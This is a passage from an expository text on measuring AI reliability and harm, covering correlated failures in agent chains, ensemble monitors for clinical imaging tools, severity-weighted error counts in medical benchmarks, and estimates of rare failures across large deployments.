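where C is the covariance between their successes. A positive correlation makes C positive, so the components succeed together more often and also fail together more often. This helps a chain, which needs both to succeed, and hurts a pair of backups, which fails when both do. On dangerous cases, the either-alarm rule treats the detectors as backups and the both-alarm rule treats them as a chain. On safe cases the roles are reversed, because the either-alarm rule avoids a false alarm only if both detectors stay silent.

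Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) prove these results in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* and measure the effect in AI agents. They gave 6,000 retail and finance tasks, such as applying a refund policy, to a Mistral model, passed its output to a second copy of the same model, and used ordinary code to mark both outputs.

| | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents succeed | 38.1% | 59.7% |
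| Both agents fail | 14.6% | 36.3% |

Multiplying the success rates would have understated the chain's reliability by about 22 percentage points. This error works against only someone who relies on one agent to cover for the other, although the paper's abstract says it "runs against the operator".

The handoff may explain part of the overlap, because a bad output from the first agent makes the second agent's job harder. But it can't explain all of it, because copies that worked separately on the same task also tended to fail together. Both agents failed on 90% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. When the second agent was a model from a different company, the figure fell to 79%. The models were fairly small and their outputs had little randomness, which may have made the copies more alike than they would be in other settings.

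Multiplying the steps' success rates gives a chain's exact reliability, without assuming independence, if each rate is measured only on cases where the earlier steps succeeded. The first Mistral copy succeeded on 60.6% of tasks. The second succeeded on 63% of all tasks, but on 98.6% of those the first had completed correctly. Multiplying 60.6% by 98.6% gives the chain's observed success rate of 59.7%.

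*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes this calculation for agents with three layers of safety checks. In its care-robot example, the first layer checks that the plan follows the caregiver's instructions and the rules, the second checks that conditions in the building allow it, and the third controls the robot's movements. If only the layers' separate success rates are known, the Fréchet–Hoeffding lower limit still applies. For example, if each layer holds 99% of the time, all three hold at the same time at least 97% of the time.

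### What pairwise data leave open

Pairwise figures don't determine how often a chain of three or more steps succeeds, just as they don't determine the accuracy of a vote. In an example from Bhardwaj and colleagues, three steps each succeed on 60% of cases, and each pair succeeds together on 46.5%. The whole chain could then succeed on anywhere from 33.0% to 46.5% of cases. The table shows the two extremes.

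| | Worst for the chain | Best for the chain |
|---|---|---|
| All three succeed | 33.0% | 46.5% |
| Exactly two succeed | 40.4% | 0% |
| Exactly one succeeds | 0% | 40.4% |
| None succeeds | 26.5% | 13.0% |
| At least two of three succeed | 73.5% | 46.5% |
| At least one succeeds | 73.5% | 87.0% |

The worst arrangement for the chain is the best one for a rule that needs two of the three stages to succeed. A chain of three can also do worse than independence predicts even when every pair of stages is positively correlated. For example, if each stage succeeded on 60% of cases, independent stages would succeed together on 36% of cases for each pair and 21.6% for the whole chain. If each pair instead succeeded together on 37%, the chain could succeed on anywhere from 14% to 31%.

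A Gaussian copula fitted to the pairs in the table predicts that all three stages succeed on 39.2% of cases. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that more data can make this kind of estimate more misleading. They simulated cases from the worst arrangement, where the true success rate was 33.0%, fitted the copula, and calculated a lower limit that should have been at or below the true rate in 95% of trials. It was at or below the true rate in only 36% of trials with 250 cases each, and in only 1% of trials with 2,000 cases each, because the extra data narrowed the estimate around 39.2%. When the simulated cases came from a Gaussian copula, the limit was at or below the true rate in 94% to 96% of trials.

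They chose that arrangement because it was the most damaging one possible. The possible error was smaller in their real data. Four copies of one model attempted the same 717 tasks, and all four succeeded on 53.3%. If the single and pairwise success rates are taken as exact, they alone limit that figure to between about 51% and 56%. Adding the rates at which each group of three succeeded narrowed the range to between 52.7% and 53.4%.

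The proposed certificate also allows for sampling error. It is the lowest success rate among all arrangements compatible with the measured rates. The guaranteed minimum was about 25% from single and pairwise rates, and 41% with groups of three added. Counting the tasks on which all four succeeded gives a better guarantee, with a standard 95% lower limit of about 50%. The certificate is therefore mainly useful when a team has tested parts of a chain together but not the whole chain.

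### Agreement as a warning on brain scans

An ensemble can also show how far to trust a detector's answer without changing it. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at Stanford University to monitor tools that look for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. Five models with different architectures, all trained for the same task, read each scan alongside the tool. The percentage of them that agree with the tool, from 0% to 100%, gives the radiologist a confidence level for that scan. The monitor needs only the tool's answer, so it works with commercial products whose internal workings are secret.

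Fang and colleagues tested the monitor on nearly 3,000 scans. They counted a false alarm when it signalled low confidence in a correct answer. Carey, in *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model*, reports that on scans the tool called positive, the monitor improved accuracy by up to 38.57% with a false-alarm rate below 1%. This held whether 30% of patients had a bleed, as in emergency care, or 5%, as in outpatient care. The gain depends on radiologists correcting the errors the monitor flags.

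The large gain came from warnings about positive calls, which can only expose false positives, so it does not mean that the monitor found many missed bleeds. To catch a bleed that the tool missed, the monitor has to question a negative call, and those warnings helped less. They gave modest gains when 30% of patients had a bleed, but when bleeds were rare, Fang and colleagues found that false alarms often outweighed the benefit.

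When 5% of patients had a bleed, 98% of the tool's negative calls were correct. If the monitor flagged half of the wrong negative calls and 5% of the correct ones, then out of 1,000 negative calls it would flag 10 missed bleeds and 49 patients without a bleed.

The tool can also miss many bleeds even when most of its negative calls are correct. When 15% of patients had a bleed, 93% of its negative calls were correct, but calling every scan negative would have been right 85% of the time. If the tool correctly cleared 95% of patients without a bleed, then among 1,000 patients it would have missed about 61 of the 150 bleeds, or four in ten.

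Four or five monitoring models worked best, and performance levelled off after about a quarter of the training data. The monitor's errors typically came from very subtle bleeds or features that looked like bleeds, which radiologists also find difficult. Fang and colleagues also found differences in performance by gender, age and race. The monitor would need to be trained on new labelled data for each new medical task.

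A hospital that uses such warnings also has to decide how many cases to refer to a doctor. Konuk, Welch and colleagues studied this in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, using ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients, each assessed by about 14 doctors. An AI model classified the cases it was most certain about, and doctors classified the rest. With the right share of referrals, the combination did better than either the model or the doctors alone, but beyond a certain point, referring more cases made the results worse. On images from unfamiliar ultrasound machines, the combination raised the F1 score by about 4% and used 75% less of the doctors' time.

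The best referral share varied widely. For patients from the same hospitals as the training data, one model did best when it handled 95% of cases itself, and another when it handled 60%. In unfamiliar hospitals, the doctors had to see more cases. These results are probably somewhat too favorable, because the researchers reported the best referral share found on the test cases. They also tested a rule under which a model and a less experienced doctor both assessed each patient, and an expert decided whenever they disagreed or the model was too uncertain. This rule gave similar gains, and its results depended less on the choice of model.

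### Showing disagreement to the user

*Leveraging imperfection with MEDLEY* (Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane, 2026) argues that medical systems should show doctors where models disagree instead of settling the disagreement by vote. A vote discards minority answers, and one of them may correctly identify a rare disease. A single confident answer can also encourage doctors to trust the system too much. Under MEDLEY, doctors would see the competing diagnoses and information about how each model was trained.

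In one demonstration, more than 30 language models suggested diagnoses for 12 invented patients. A diagnosis counted as primary if at least 30% of the models suggested it, as an alternative if 10% to 29% did, and as a minority view if fewer did. Agreement on the leading diagnosis ranged from 48% to 95%. For a patient with a kidney disease called IgA nephropathy, the models produced 58 alternatives, some of them implausible.

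Abtahi and colleagues say these figures are not evidence of diagnostic accuracy. In each of the five cases with the highest agreement, the leading diagnosis differed from the disease in the case's title.

| Case title | Leading diagnosis | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcoidosis | Congestive heart failure | 95% |
| Behçet's disease | Deep vein thrombosis | 95% |
| Wilson's disease | Post-traumatic stress disorder | 90% |
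| Haemochromatosis | Atrial fibrillation | 85% |
| Autoimmune encephalitis | G6PD deficiency with haemolytic anaemia | 85% |

Some of these may be complications of the disease in the title, as heart failure can be of sarcoidosis, and others may be labelling mistakes in the paper. But if the titles are the correct diagnoses, the models agreed most strongly on cases they got wrong. In at least five of the seven cases with lower agreement, the leading diagnosis matched the title.

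In Karolinska Institutet's interview *A new paradigm for medical AI* (2026), Abtahi says the system's default screen would show only the consensus and an indicator of uncertainty, to avoid overloading doctors. They could open the other diagnoses, typically in complex or ambiguous cases. If most of the models shared an error, the screen would show high agreement, and the doctor would have little reason to look for the minority answer.

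The demonstration also gives little support to the idea that a model's origin shows when to trust its minority view. In the case of Familial Mediterranean Fever, an inherited disease, American models mentioned the disease an average of 5.6 times each and European models 2.0 times. In the Karolinska Institutet interview, Abtahi describes a model trained on data from the Eastern Mediterranean that flagged a genetic condition all the others missed. But the closest match in the paper is a hypothetical example with four models, and in the demonstration 63% of the models named the disease.

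Abtahi says MEDLEY still needs clinical studies that compare the decisions of doctors who use it with those of doctors who see a single model's answer or work without AI.

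## Counting harmful errors separately from all errors

Someone has to decide which wrong outputs are high-risk before evaluators can count them. It is best to decide before the test, because people who have seen a system's mistakes may be tempted to excuse them.

### Deciding which errors are dangerous

One question in RadSaFE-200, the radiology test that Wind and colleagues built, describes a chest X-ray of a newborn with scimitar syndrome, a rare defect of the lung's blood vessels. Two of the wrong options name conditions that call for different treatment, so a radiologist labelled them high-risk. The other wrong option names an overlapping condition that wouldn't change the treatment, so choosing it is an ordinary error. A third of the test's 865 answer options are high-risk, but 62 of the 200 questions have none, so no model can make a high-risk error on those.

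Written answers have no fixed options to label, so *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) lists what a doctor might do in each of 100 cases based on real questions from primary care doctors to specialists. Eight language models suggested actions, which the researchers condensed to 4,249. Three physicians then rated every action from 1 to 9. A rating of 9 means that leaving the action out could cause severe harm, and a rating of 1 means that recommending it could. Ratings of 8 and 2 stand for moderate harm, 7 and 3 for mild harm, and 4 to 6 for uncertain cases.

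A scale with two levels of harm is simpler to apply than one with several, but it puts a temporary injury and a death in the same category. Either kind of scale should rate the severity of harm separately from its likelihood. *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical answers in several languages, combines the two in one five-point score. Its lowest score covers both possible death and a high likelihood of serious harm, so readers can't tell which the rater meant.

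Labellers sometimes disagree, and the rule for settling disagreements affects the results. Wu and colleagues count an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe, and otherwise move it down a level. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) instead uses the more severe label when two clinicians disagree.

Suppose three labellers each recognise 80% of the truly severe errors, independently of one another. If all three must agree before an error is labelled severe, only 51% of those errors will get the label. If one labeller is enough, 99% will. But if each labeller also calls 10% of the milder errors severe, the one-labeller rule would mislabel 27% of the milder errors, while the unanimous rule would mislabel 0.1%. Rates of severe error from studies with different rules are therefore not comparable.

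### Checking that labellers agree

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two labellers, adjusted for chance in the same way as evaluators adjust similarity between two models. It is 0 when the labellers agree no more than expected by chance, and 1 when they always agree. A second radiologist relabelled all the options in RadSaFE-200 without seeing the original labels. The two labellers agreed on whether an option was high-risk for 59.8% of options. Chance alone would produce agreement on 43.7%, so kappa was (0.598 − 0.437) ÷ (1 − 0.437) = 0.29, which is low.

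The main cause was that the second radiologist called 69.0% of options high-risk, compared with 33.4% for the first. Only 77% of the options are wrong answers, so unless the second radiologist flagged many correct answers, they considered about nine in ten wrong answers high-risk. With those labels, the high-risk error rate would be almost the same as the overall error rate, so the two could hardly move in different directions.

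Wind and colleagues attribute the gap to experience, since only the first radiologist was board-certified, and they base all their main results on that radiologist's labels. This makes their comparisons between systems consistent, but the rates, and possibly some of the comparisons, still depend on one person's threshold for calling an error dangerous.

A high agreement figure can also mislead. Wu and colleagues report 95.5% agreement on appropriate and inappropriate actions, but they count three ratings as agreeing if they fall within three neighbouring points. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 therefore count as agreement, although they stand for mild, moderate and severe harm. The figure shows that the physicians mostly agreed on whether to take an action, but it is weaker evidence that they agreed on how harmful a mistake would be.

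Language models are a cheaper source of labels. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) uses a panel of them to score the harm in medical answers. It also cites work by Nasser in which language-model judges showed almost no agreement on absolute scores (0.042 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Anyone using such labels should compare them with human labels for a sample of the same outputs.

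### Three scores for harm

The high-risk error rate is the number of high-risk errors divided by the number of cases. Dividing by the number of errors instead can make an improvement look like a decline. If a system makes 100 errors, 10 of them high-risk, and its developers fix 50 of the harmless ones, the high-risk share of its errors rises from 10% to 20%, even though the system is no more dangerous.

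Expected harm combines how often errors happen with how bad they are. Each level of severity gets a weight, and

expected harm per case = Σ (share of cases with an error at that level) × (weight of that level).

This calculation assumes that someone acts on every error. If users catch some errors in time, each term should also be multiplied by the chance that they miss it.

A confident high-risk error is a high-risk error that the system makes with confidence above a preset threshold. These errors need a separate count because a common safeguard, sending low-confidence outputs to a person, would miss them.

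### When the more accurate system does more harm

Suppose a single model and an ensemble each handle the same 1,000 cases. The single model makes 100 errors, of which 10 are high-risk. The ensemble makes 80, of which 20 are high-risk. This could happen if the members make their harmless errors on different cases, so the vote corrects them, but two members at a time make the same high-risk errors.

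An ordinary error has a weight of 1 in the table below, and a high-risk error has the weight shown.

| | Single model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 92% |
| Ordinary errors | 90 | 60 |
| High-risk errors | 10 | 20 |
| Total harm if a high-risk error counts as 1 | 100 | 80 |
| Total harm if it counts as 3 | 120 | 120 |
| Total harm if it counts as 10 | 190 | 260 |

The ensemble avoids 30 ordinary errors and adds 10 high-risk ones. It therefore does less harm if a high-risk error is less than three times as bad as an ordinary one, and more harm if it is over three times as bad. That value is the break-even weight:

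break-even weight = ordinary errors avoided ÷ high-risk errors added.

The counts of high-risk errors are small, so the evaluator also needs to check whether the difference could be due to chance, which depends on which cases the errors fall on. If the two systems made their high-risk errors on entirely different cases, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 20 would occur about one time in ten even if both systems were equally dangerous. If the ensemble repeated all 10 of the single model's high-risk errors and added 10 more, a result that one-sided would occur by chance only about one time in 500.

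### Are severity weights arbitrary?

One objection to measuring expected harm is that nobody can say how many misnamed cysts are as bad as one missed brain bleed, so an evaluator could choose a weight that makes a favoured system win.

Accuracy gives every error a weight of 1, which is also a choice and usually a poor one. It is better to report both counts and the break-even weight. If the break-even weight is three, people who disagree about whether a dangerous error is 10 or 100 times as bad as an ordinary one can still agree on which system to prefer, because both values are above three. If one system makes fewer errors of both kinds, no weight is needed.

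With more than two levels of severity, the break-even point depends on more than one weight. Suppose a new system avoids 30 mild errors but adds two moderate errors and one severe one. If a mild error has a weight of 1, the new system does more harm whenever twice the moderate weight plus the severe weight exceeds 30. It therefore does less harm than the old system if the moderate and severe weights are 5 and 15, but more if they are 8 and 24.

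Wu and colleagues weighted mild, moderate and severe harm at 1, 8 and 24. They tried many combinations and picked the lowest weights at which small changes hardly altered the ranking of the models. A slightly different choice would therefore be unlikely to produce a different winner, but this doesn't show that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one. The ranking could be stable simply because severe errors dominate it.

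### What changed the error rates in RadSaFE-200

Wind and colleagues gave their 200 multiple-choice questions to 34 models under six conditions. All the models were ones that anyone can download, so the results may not hold for the strongest commercial systems. The conditions differed in the text that came with each question:

- Closed-book: no text.
- Standard retrieval: passages that a single search found in Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference.
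- Agentic retrieval: a report that an AI system compiled from several searches of Radiopaedia.
- Maximum context: as much retrieved text as the model could take in.
- Clean evidence: a short explanation of the correct answer, written by a radiologist who knew it.
- Conflict evidence: the same explanation with one distracting sentence added.

The table gives averages over the 34 models, in order of accuracy. The fourth column is calculated from the two before it.

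| Condition | Accuracy | High-risk error rate | High-risk share of all errors | Confident high-risk error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 73.5% | 12.0% | 45% | 8.0% |
| Maximum context | 74.0% | 10.6% | 41% | 6.0% |
| Standard retrieval | 76.0% | 9.6% | 40% | 5.7% |
| Agentic retrieval | 78.1% | 10.3% | 47% | 8.0% |
| Conflict evidence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 47% | 2.3% |
| Clean evidence | 94.1% | 2.6% | 44% | 1.6% |

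Agentic retrieval was more accurate than standard retrieval, but it had higher rates of both high-risk errors overall and confident high-risk errors. Over 1,000 questions, switching from standard to agentic retrieval would avoid 28 ordinary errors and add 7 high-risk ones. Agentic retrieval therefore did more harm if a high-risk error is more than four times as bad as an ordinary one.

However, the rise in high-risk errors depends heavily on two questions. Each question counts for half a percentage point of a model's error rate, and the increases on these two add up to more than the overall rise. The number of models making a high-risk error went from 6 to all 34 on a question about the chest, and from 4 to 31 on one about the brain. Models made fewer high-risk errors on other questions, which offset part of this increase. Every model received the same report for a given question, so one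 misleading report could cause errors in almost all of them. The results from the 34 models are therefore far from 34 independent tests of agentic retrieval.

The rise also disappears when Wind and colleagues leave out the 31 questions they wrote from Radiopaedia cases, which they did to check whether overlap with the retrieved text had distorted the results. Without those questions, the high-risk error rate was 10.2% under both kinds of retrieval. Confident high-risk errors still rose, from 6.2% to 8.0%, so the evidence for that change is stronger.

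Across the six conditions, accuracy and safety mostly rose and fell together. The conditions rank in the same order by accuracy and by high-risk errors, except that standard and agentic retrieval swap places. Clean evidence improved accuracy and reduced high-risk errors for all 34 models. High-risk errors made up about the same share of the remaining errors as before, so clean evidence prevented high-risk and other errors at about the same rate.

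Clean evidence shows what ideal information could achieve, but no hospital could supply it, because its author already knew the answer. The gains were also sensitive to distraction. Adding one sentence lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points but raised the high-risk error rate by about a third.

Wind and colleagues calculate that the condition explained 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, while model family explained only 8%. They conclude that safety depends more on how people deploy a model than on which model they choose. But two of the six conditions more or less gave the models the answer, which makes the effect of the condition look larger than it would among realistic options.

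Under closed-book conditions, 15 of the 200 questions produced almost half of all high-risk errors, and on one of them 33 of the 34 models chose a dangerous answer. A team would probably learn more about the danger from reading those 15 questions than from the average rate.

### What "confidence" means in this study

Wind and colleagues measured confidence by how concentrated a model's answers were, since the models didn't state how confident they were. They put each question to most of the models 20 times, with some randomness. A model that gave the same answer every time had a confidence of 1, and the threshold for a confident error was 0.80. On a question with four options, reaching that threshold takes at least 19 matching answers out of 20. The score measures how stable an answer is, so a model that repeats the same mistake 20 times also gets a 1.

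By this measure, agentic retrieval made high-risk errors more stable. About 78% of them were confident, compared with about 59% under standard retrieval. This is probably because the models saw a single organised report, which led them to the same wrong answer each time.

Under closed-book conditions, average confidence was 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors. Wind and colleagues conclude from gaps like this that confidence can't separate safe answers from dangerous ones, but averages alone can't show that. If every correct answer had a confidence of 95% and every high-risk error 88%, a cutoff at 90% would separate them perfectly. An AUROC for correct answers against high-risk errors would show how much the two groups' confidence scores overlap.

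### Repeated runs and ensembles

Voting over repeated runs lowered the high-risk error rate only from 9.4% to 9.1% under closed-book conditions and from 7.4% to 6.9% with standard retrieval. The rate stayed at 2.8% with conflict evidence. Average confidence was about 95% or higher in all three conditions, so the runs rarely disagreed and voting could correct few errors.

Each of the four ensembles had three models. One combined mid-sized models from different developers, one combined large models, one used three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen model, and one mixed sizes and developers. The table compares each ensemble's high-risk error rate with the rates of its member with the fewest high-risk errors and its most accurate member. All figures are percentages of the 200 questions.

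| Ensemble and condition | Accuracy of ensemble | Accuracy of most accurate member | High-risk errors, ensemble | High-risk errors, safest member | High-risk errors, most accurate member | Synchronised failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized, closed-book | 86.5 | 86.9 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Mid-sized, standard retrieval | 86.0 | 86.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Mid-sized, conflict evidence | 95.5 | 94.9 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
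| Large, closed-book | 85.5 | 88.4 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Large, standard retrieval | 87.0 | 87.4 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Large, conflict evidence | 95.0 | 96.4 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Qwen, closed-book | 80.0 | 79.9 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| Qwen, standard retrieval | 82.5 | 84.0 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Qwen, conflict evidence | 94.0 | 94.4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Mixed, closed-book | 80.0 | 82.9 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
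| Mixed, standard retrieval | 86.5 | 87.4 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Mixed, conflict evidence | 95.0 | 94.9 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

These numbers come from the paper's supplementary table. The main figure reverses the sign for errors, so a negative bar there means the ensemble made more high-risk errors than its best member. Scores on 200 questions should be multiples of 0.5 percentage points, but many of the members' accuracies aren't, so differences of 0.1 points are not meaningful.

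Compared with their safest member, the ensembles made fewer high-risk errors in one of the 12 comparisons, the same number in four and more in seven. This test is harder on the ensembles than any real choice between an ensemble and a single model, because Wind and colleagues pick the best member separately for each measure. With conflict evidence, for example, the safest member of the mixed ensemble was not the most accurate one, so a hospital choosing a single model could not have had the strengths of both. Compared with their most accurate member, the ensembles made fewer high-risk errors in four comparisons, the same number in four and more in four. Both tests also favour the members, because the best member is chosen by its results on the same questions used for the comparison.

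The ensembles were not consistently safer than one well-chosen model, but the evidence that they were more dangerous is weak because most of the differences are only one to four questions.

Confident high-risk errors are harder to compare, because the study calculates confidence differently for ensembles. It takes the share of each member's runs that gave that member's most common answer, then averages the three shares. If each member gave the same answer on every run, the ensemble's confidence would be 100%, even if the three members disagreed with each other. This definition could partly explain the ensembles' higher rates of confident high-risk error.

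Synchronised failures averaged 5.9% under closed-book conditions, 6.5% with standard retrieval and 2.0% with conflict evidence. The ensemble adds no wrong answers in these cases, because each member would have made the same error by itself. Wind and colleagues nevertheless call synchronised failure a new failure mode that ensembles introduce.

With standard retrieval, the ensemble of large models was wrong on 26 questions, and 18 of these were synchronised failures, in which all three members chose the same wrong answer. Only 10 of the ensemble's errors were high-risk, so at least 8 of the 18 synchronised failures were not. Because the synchronised failure rate includes errors that are not high-risk, unanimous high-risk errors need a separate count.

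### Harm from leaving things out

Wu and colleagues checked each written plan against their list of actions, so they could count both dangerous choices and omissions, such as failing to mention an urgent test. A multiple-choice exam can detect the dangerous choices but not the omissions. Across 20 language models and four AI tools built for clinicians, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

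They also scored an imaginary adviser that recommended nothing, and it made severe errors in 37% of cases. Counting only harmful advice would miss all of these errors.

The share of omissions may be too high. The language model that did the grading often marked an action as missing when the plan only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned follow-up or advice to the patient, which some models may not have treated as part of the task. The rates describe what could happen if a doctor followed the plan exactly and added nothing.

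Wu and colleagues also tested teams in which one model revised its own answer, a different model revised it, or one model merged several answers. Some teams did better than the best single model and others did worse, and the results depended heavily on whether a strong model made the final revision. Answers reviewed by a different model scored an average of 2.6 points higher than self-reviewed answers. These comparisons use a severity-weighted F1 score that combines harmful advice with omissions, so they don't show how much the teams reduced severe errors alone.

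### Two kinds of error in triage

In triage, where a system decides how urgently a patient needs care, the two main errors are missing a serious case and sending a healthy patient for urgent care. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which compares language models with physicians, reports separate rates for harm and unnecessary escalation.

*AI can pass medical exams, but clinical safety remains a problem* (Van Oyen, 2026) does the same for 20 models on 900 simulated patients, 640 of whom had serious conditions. GPT-5.2 missed about 2% of the serious cases and escalated 40% of the benign ones. Claude Opus 5.5 missed 1.9% and escalated 28%. Claude was at least about as good on misses and clearly better on unnecessary escalations, so choosing between the two models doesn't require a severity weight.

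Van Oyen runs Cortico, whose own software performs this kind of triage. The labels are based on general data about how serious each disease is, not on clinicians' judgments of the individual cases. The results still show why evaluators should break down missed cases by disease, even when the overall rate is low. GPT-6 Astra missed only 14 of the 640 serious cases, but 11 of those 14 were among the 25 patients with pancreatic cancer.

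## From risk per case to risk across a whole deployment

The harm that a system does depends on how often people use it as well as on how often it fails.

### The expected count and the chance of at least one

Let p be the chance that one use produces a harmful output, and n the number of uses. The expected number of harmful outputs is np. The chance that one use does no harm is 1 − p, so if failures are independent, the chance that all n uses do no harm is (1 − p)^n. Aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful output, is therefore

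1 − (1 − p)^n.

If one output in 100,000 is harmful and people use the system a million times, the expected number of harmful outputs is 10, and the aggregate risk, meaning the chance of at least one, is 99.995%. If the developers then halve the error rate while use grows tenfold, the expected number rises to 50, five times as many as before. The aggregate risk hardly changes, because it was already close to 100%.

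| Expected number of harmful outputs | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 63.2% |
| 3 | 95.0% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

The expected number of failures and the chance of at least one are almost equal when the expected number is small, but not when it is close to 1. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) treats them as equal in a footnote about a million daily queries that each carry a one-in-a-million risk. The expected number is one a day, but the chance of at least one is 63%, because some days would have several and others none.

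The expected count is the right measure when harms are separate and add up, as with wrong refunds or delayed referrals. They can be weighted by severity if some are worse than others. Aggregate risk is the better measure when a single event would be unacceptable, for example because it is irreversible. Keeping that risk to 1% over a million uses requires a failure rate of about one in 100 million. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) similarly multiplies probability, severity and reach to get expected harm, but treats irreversible harm separately.

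The expected count is still correct when failures are related, but the formula for aggregate risk is not. Suppose an update has a 1% chance of containing a fault that makes one output in 1,000 harmful, and otherwise causes no harm. The average rate is one in 100,000, so the expected number over a million uses is still 10. But there is a 99% chance of no harmful outputs and a 1% chance of about 1,000, so the aggregate risk is 1%, while the formula gives nearly 100%. Pan and colleagues list this kind of dependence among the main difficulties in analysing failures recorded in real use.

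### What a clean test can rule out

A system that passes 1,000 test cases without a failure may still fail sometimes. If its failure rate is p, it has a (1 − p)^m chance of passing m cases in a row. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves open at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m), or about 3 ÷ m.

If a system passes all 1,000 cases in a test, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%. A system with that failure rate would pass the whole test about one time in 20. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't show that.

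| Cases without a failure | Highest rate not ruled out | Failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 |

Showing that the failure rate is at most one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 cases without a failure. If one case fails, supporting the same claim takes about 474,000 cases.

These limits assume that the test cases are a random sample of real use and that the system stays the same. Pan and colleagues warn that test evidence expires when the model, its reference documents or its tools change, so a team that updates its system every month can't simply add up clean cases from different versions.

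Grading errors also matter more when failures are rare. If the grader detects only half of all failures, a system with no reported failures in 1,000 test cases could still have a failure rate of 0.6%. False alarms can instead make the rate look too high. Suppose one output in 100,000 is harmful, and the grader catches it but also flags one in 10,000 harmless outputs. It would flag about 11 outputs per 100,000, only one of which is harmful.

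### When the same input comes up many times

Two systems can have the same average failure rate and still behave differently when people repeat an input, like the erratic and steady agents described earlier. Suppose people try each of 1,000 inputs 100 times.

| | Every input fails 1% of the time | 1% of inputs always fail |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in 100,000 tries | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Inputs that fail at least once | 63% | 1% |
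| Aggregate risk over 100 freshly drawn inputs, one try each | 63% | 63% |

The 63% in the second row comes from the pass@k calculation, with failures in place of successes. In the second system, all 1,000 failures come from ten inputs, so the developers could prevent them by blocking those ten. The last row is the same for both systems because each freshly drawn input has a 1% chance of failing in either one.

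Angell and colleagues measured how repetition affects five models trained to refuse harmful requests. They sent each model 313 such requests, first taking the most predictable answer and then sampling 10,000 answers with normal randomness. Another language model judged which answers were harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one in 10,000 answers |
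|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied with one answer per request but were ten points apart after 10,000 answers. A single-answer test would have missed this difference, which matters if an attacker can repeat a request many times.

The second column is sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, even a perfectly safe model would seem to give a harmful answer to 63% of the requests. The result for Olmo-3-7B shows that the judge wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of that model's answers. It may have made more mistakes on other models' answers, so when a request produced only one or two flagged answers, someone should read them.

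### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Direct testing for very rare failures soon becomes too expensive. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed predicting them from how close a model comes to failing on a smaller test. They start with the elicitation probability of a query, which is the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then define three measures for n queries:

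- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is as defined above, but each query has its own probability. If the model answers each query once and the elicitation probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, it is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Aggregate risk can be high even if worst-query risk is low, because many small probabilities add up. To forecast all three measures, Jones and colleagues use what they call the Gumbel-tail method:

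1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note what share of test queries score at least that high. In a test of 1,000 queries, this is about 1 in 1,000 for the top score and 1 in 100 for the tenth.
4. Fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithms of those shares.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n and convert the score there back to a probability. This is the forecast of worst-query risk.

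Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by a third again each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The forecast is therefore about 0.2% (an exponent of 2.67) for the worst query in 10,000, and 1.7% (an exponent of 1.78) for the worst in 100,000. A model whose riskiest query in a test of 1,000 failed once in 10,000 attempts would probably receive a query that fails about once in 60 attempts over a deployment of 100,000 queries.

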